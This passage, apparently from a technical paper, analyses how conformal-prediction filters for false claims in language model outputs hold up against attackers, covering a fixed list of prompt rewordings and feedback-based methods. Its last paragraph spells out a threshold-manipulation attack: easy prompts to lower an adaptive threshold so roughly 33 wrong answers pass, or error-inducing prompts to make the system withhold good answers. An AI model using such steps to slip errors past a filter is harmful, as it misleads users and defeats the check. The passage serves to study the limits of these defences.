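The split conformal argument extends to attackers who can only choose from a fixed list of rewordings. Suppose a developer lists 20 ways to reword any prompt, then generates and labels one response to each rewording of every calibration prompt. For each prompt, the developer uses the highest of the 20 response thresholds. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts before rewording, its highest threshold is exchangeable with theirs. The filtered response is then free of false claims with probability at least 1−α, whichever of the 20 rewordings the attacker picks.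 But calibrating on 1,000 prompts takes 20,000 labelled responses, and the guarantee doesn't cover rewordings outside the list.

The guarantees of methods that learn from feedback can hold for any sequence of prompts, including one chosen by an attacker. Adaptive conformal inference requires a correct label after every answer, and Kotte's monitor requires one for every output, answered or not. The 2026 method by Chen, Shen and colleagues for controlling the worst losses also needs outcomes as they arrive. All three methods bound averages or tails over a whole sequence, so an attacker can still choose when the errors occur.

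With the adaptive rule at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, for example, an attacker could submit 300 easy questions to lower the threshold by 0.3, then switch to prompts whose wrong answers pass the lower threshold. About 33 wrong answers could get through before the threshold returned to its starting value, and the long-run error rate would still be on target. An attacker could also submit many prompts that produce errors, raising the threshold until the system withheld good answers from other users.
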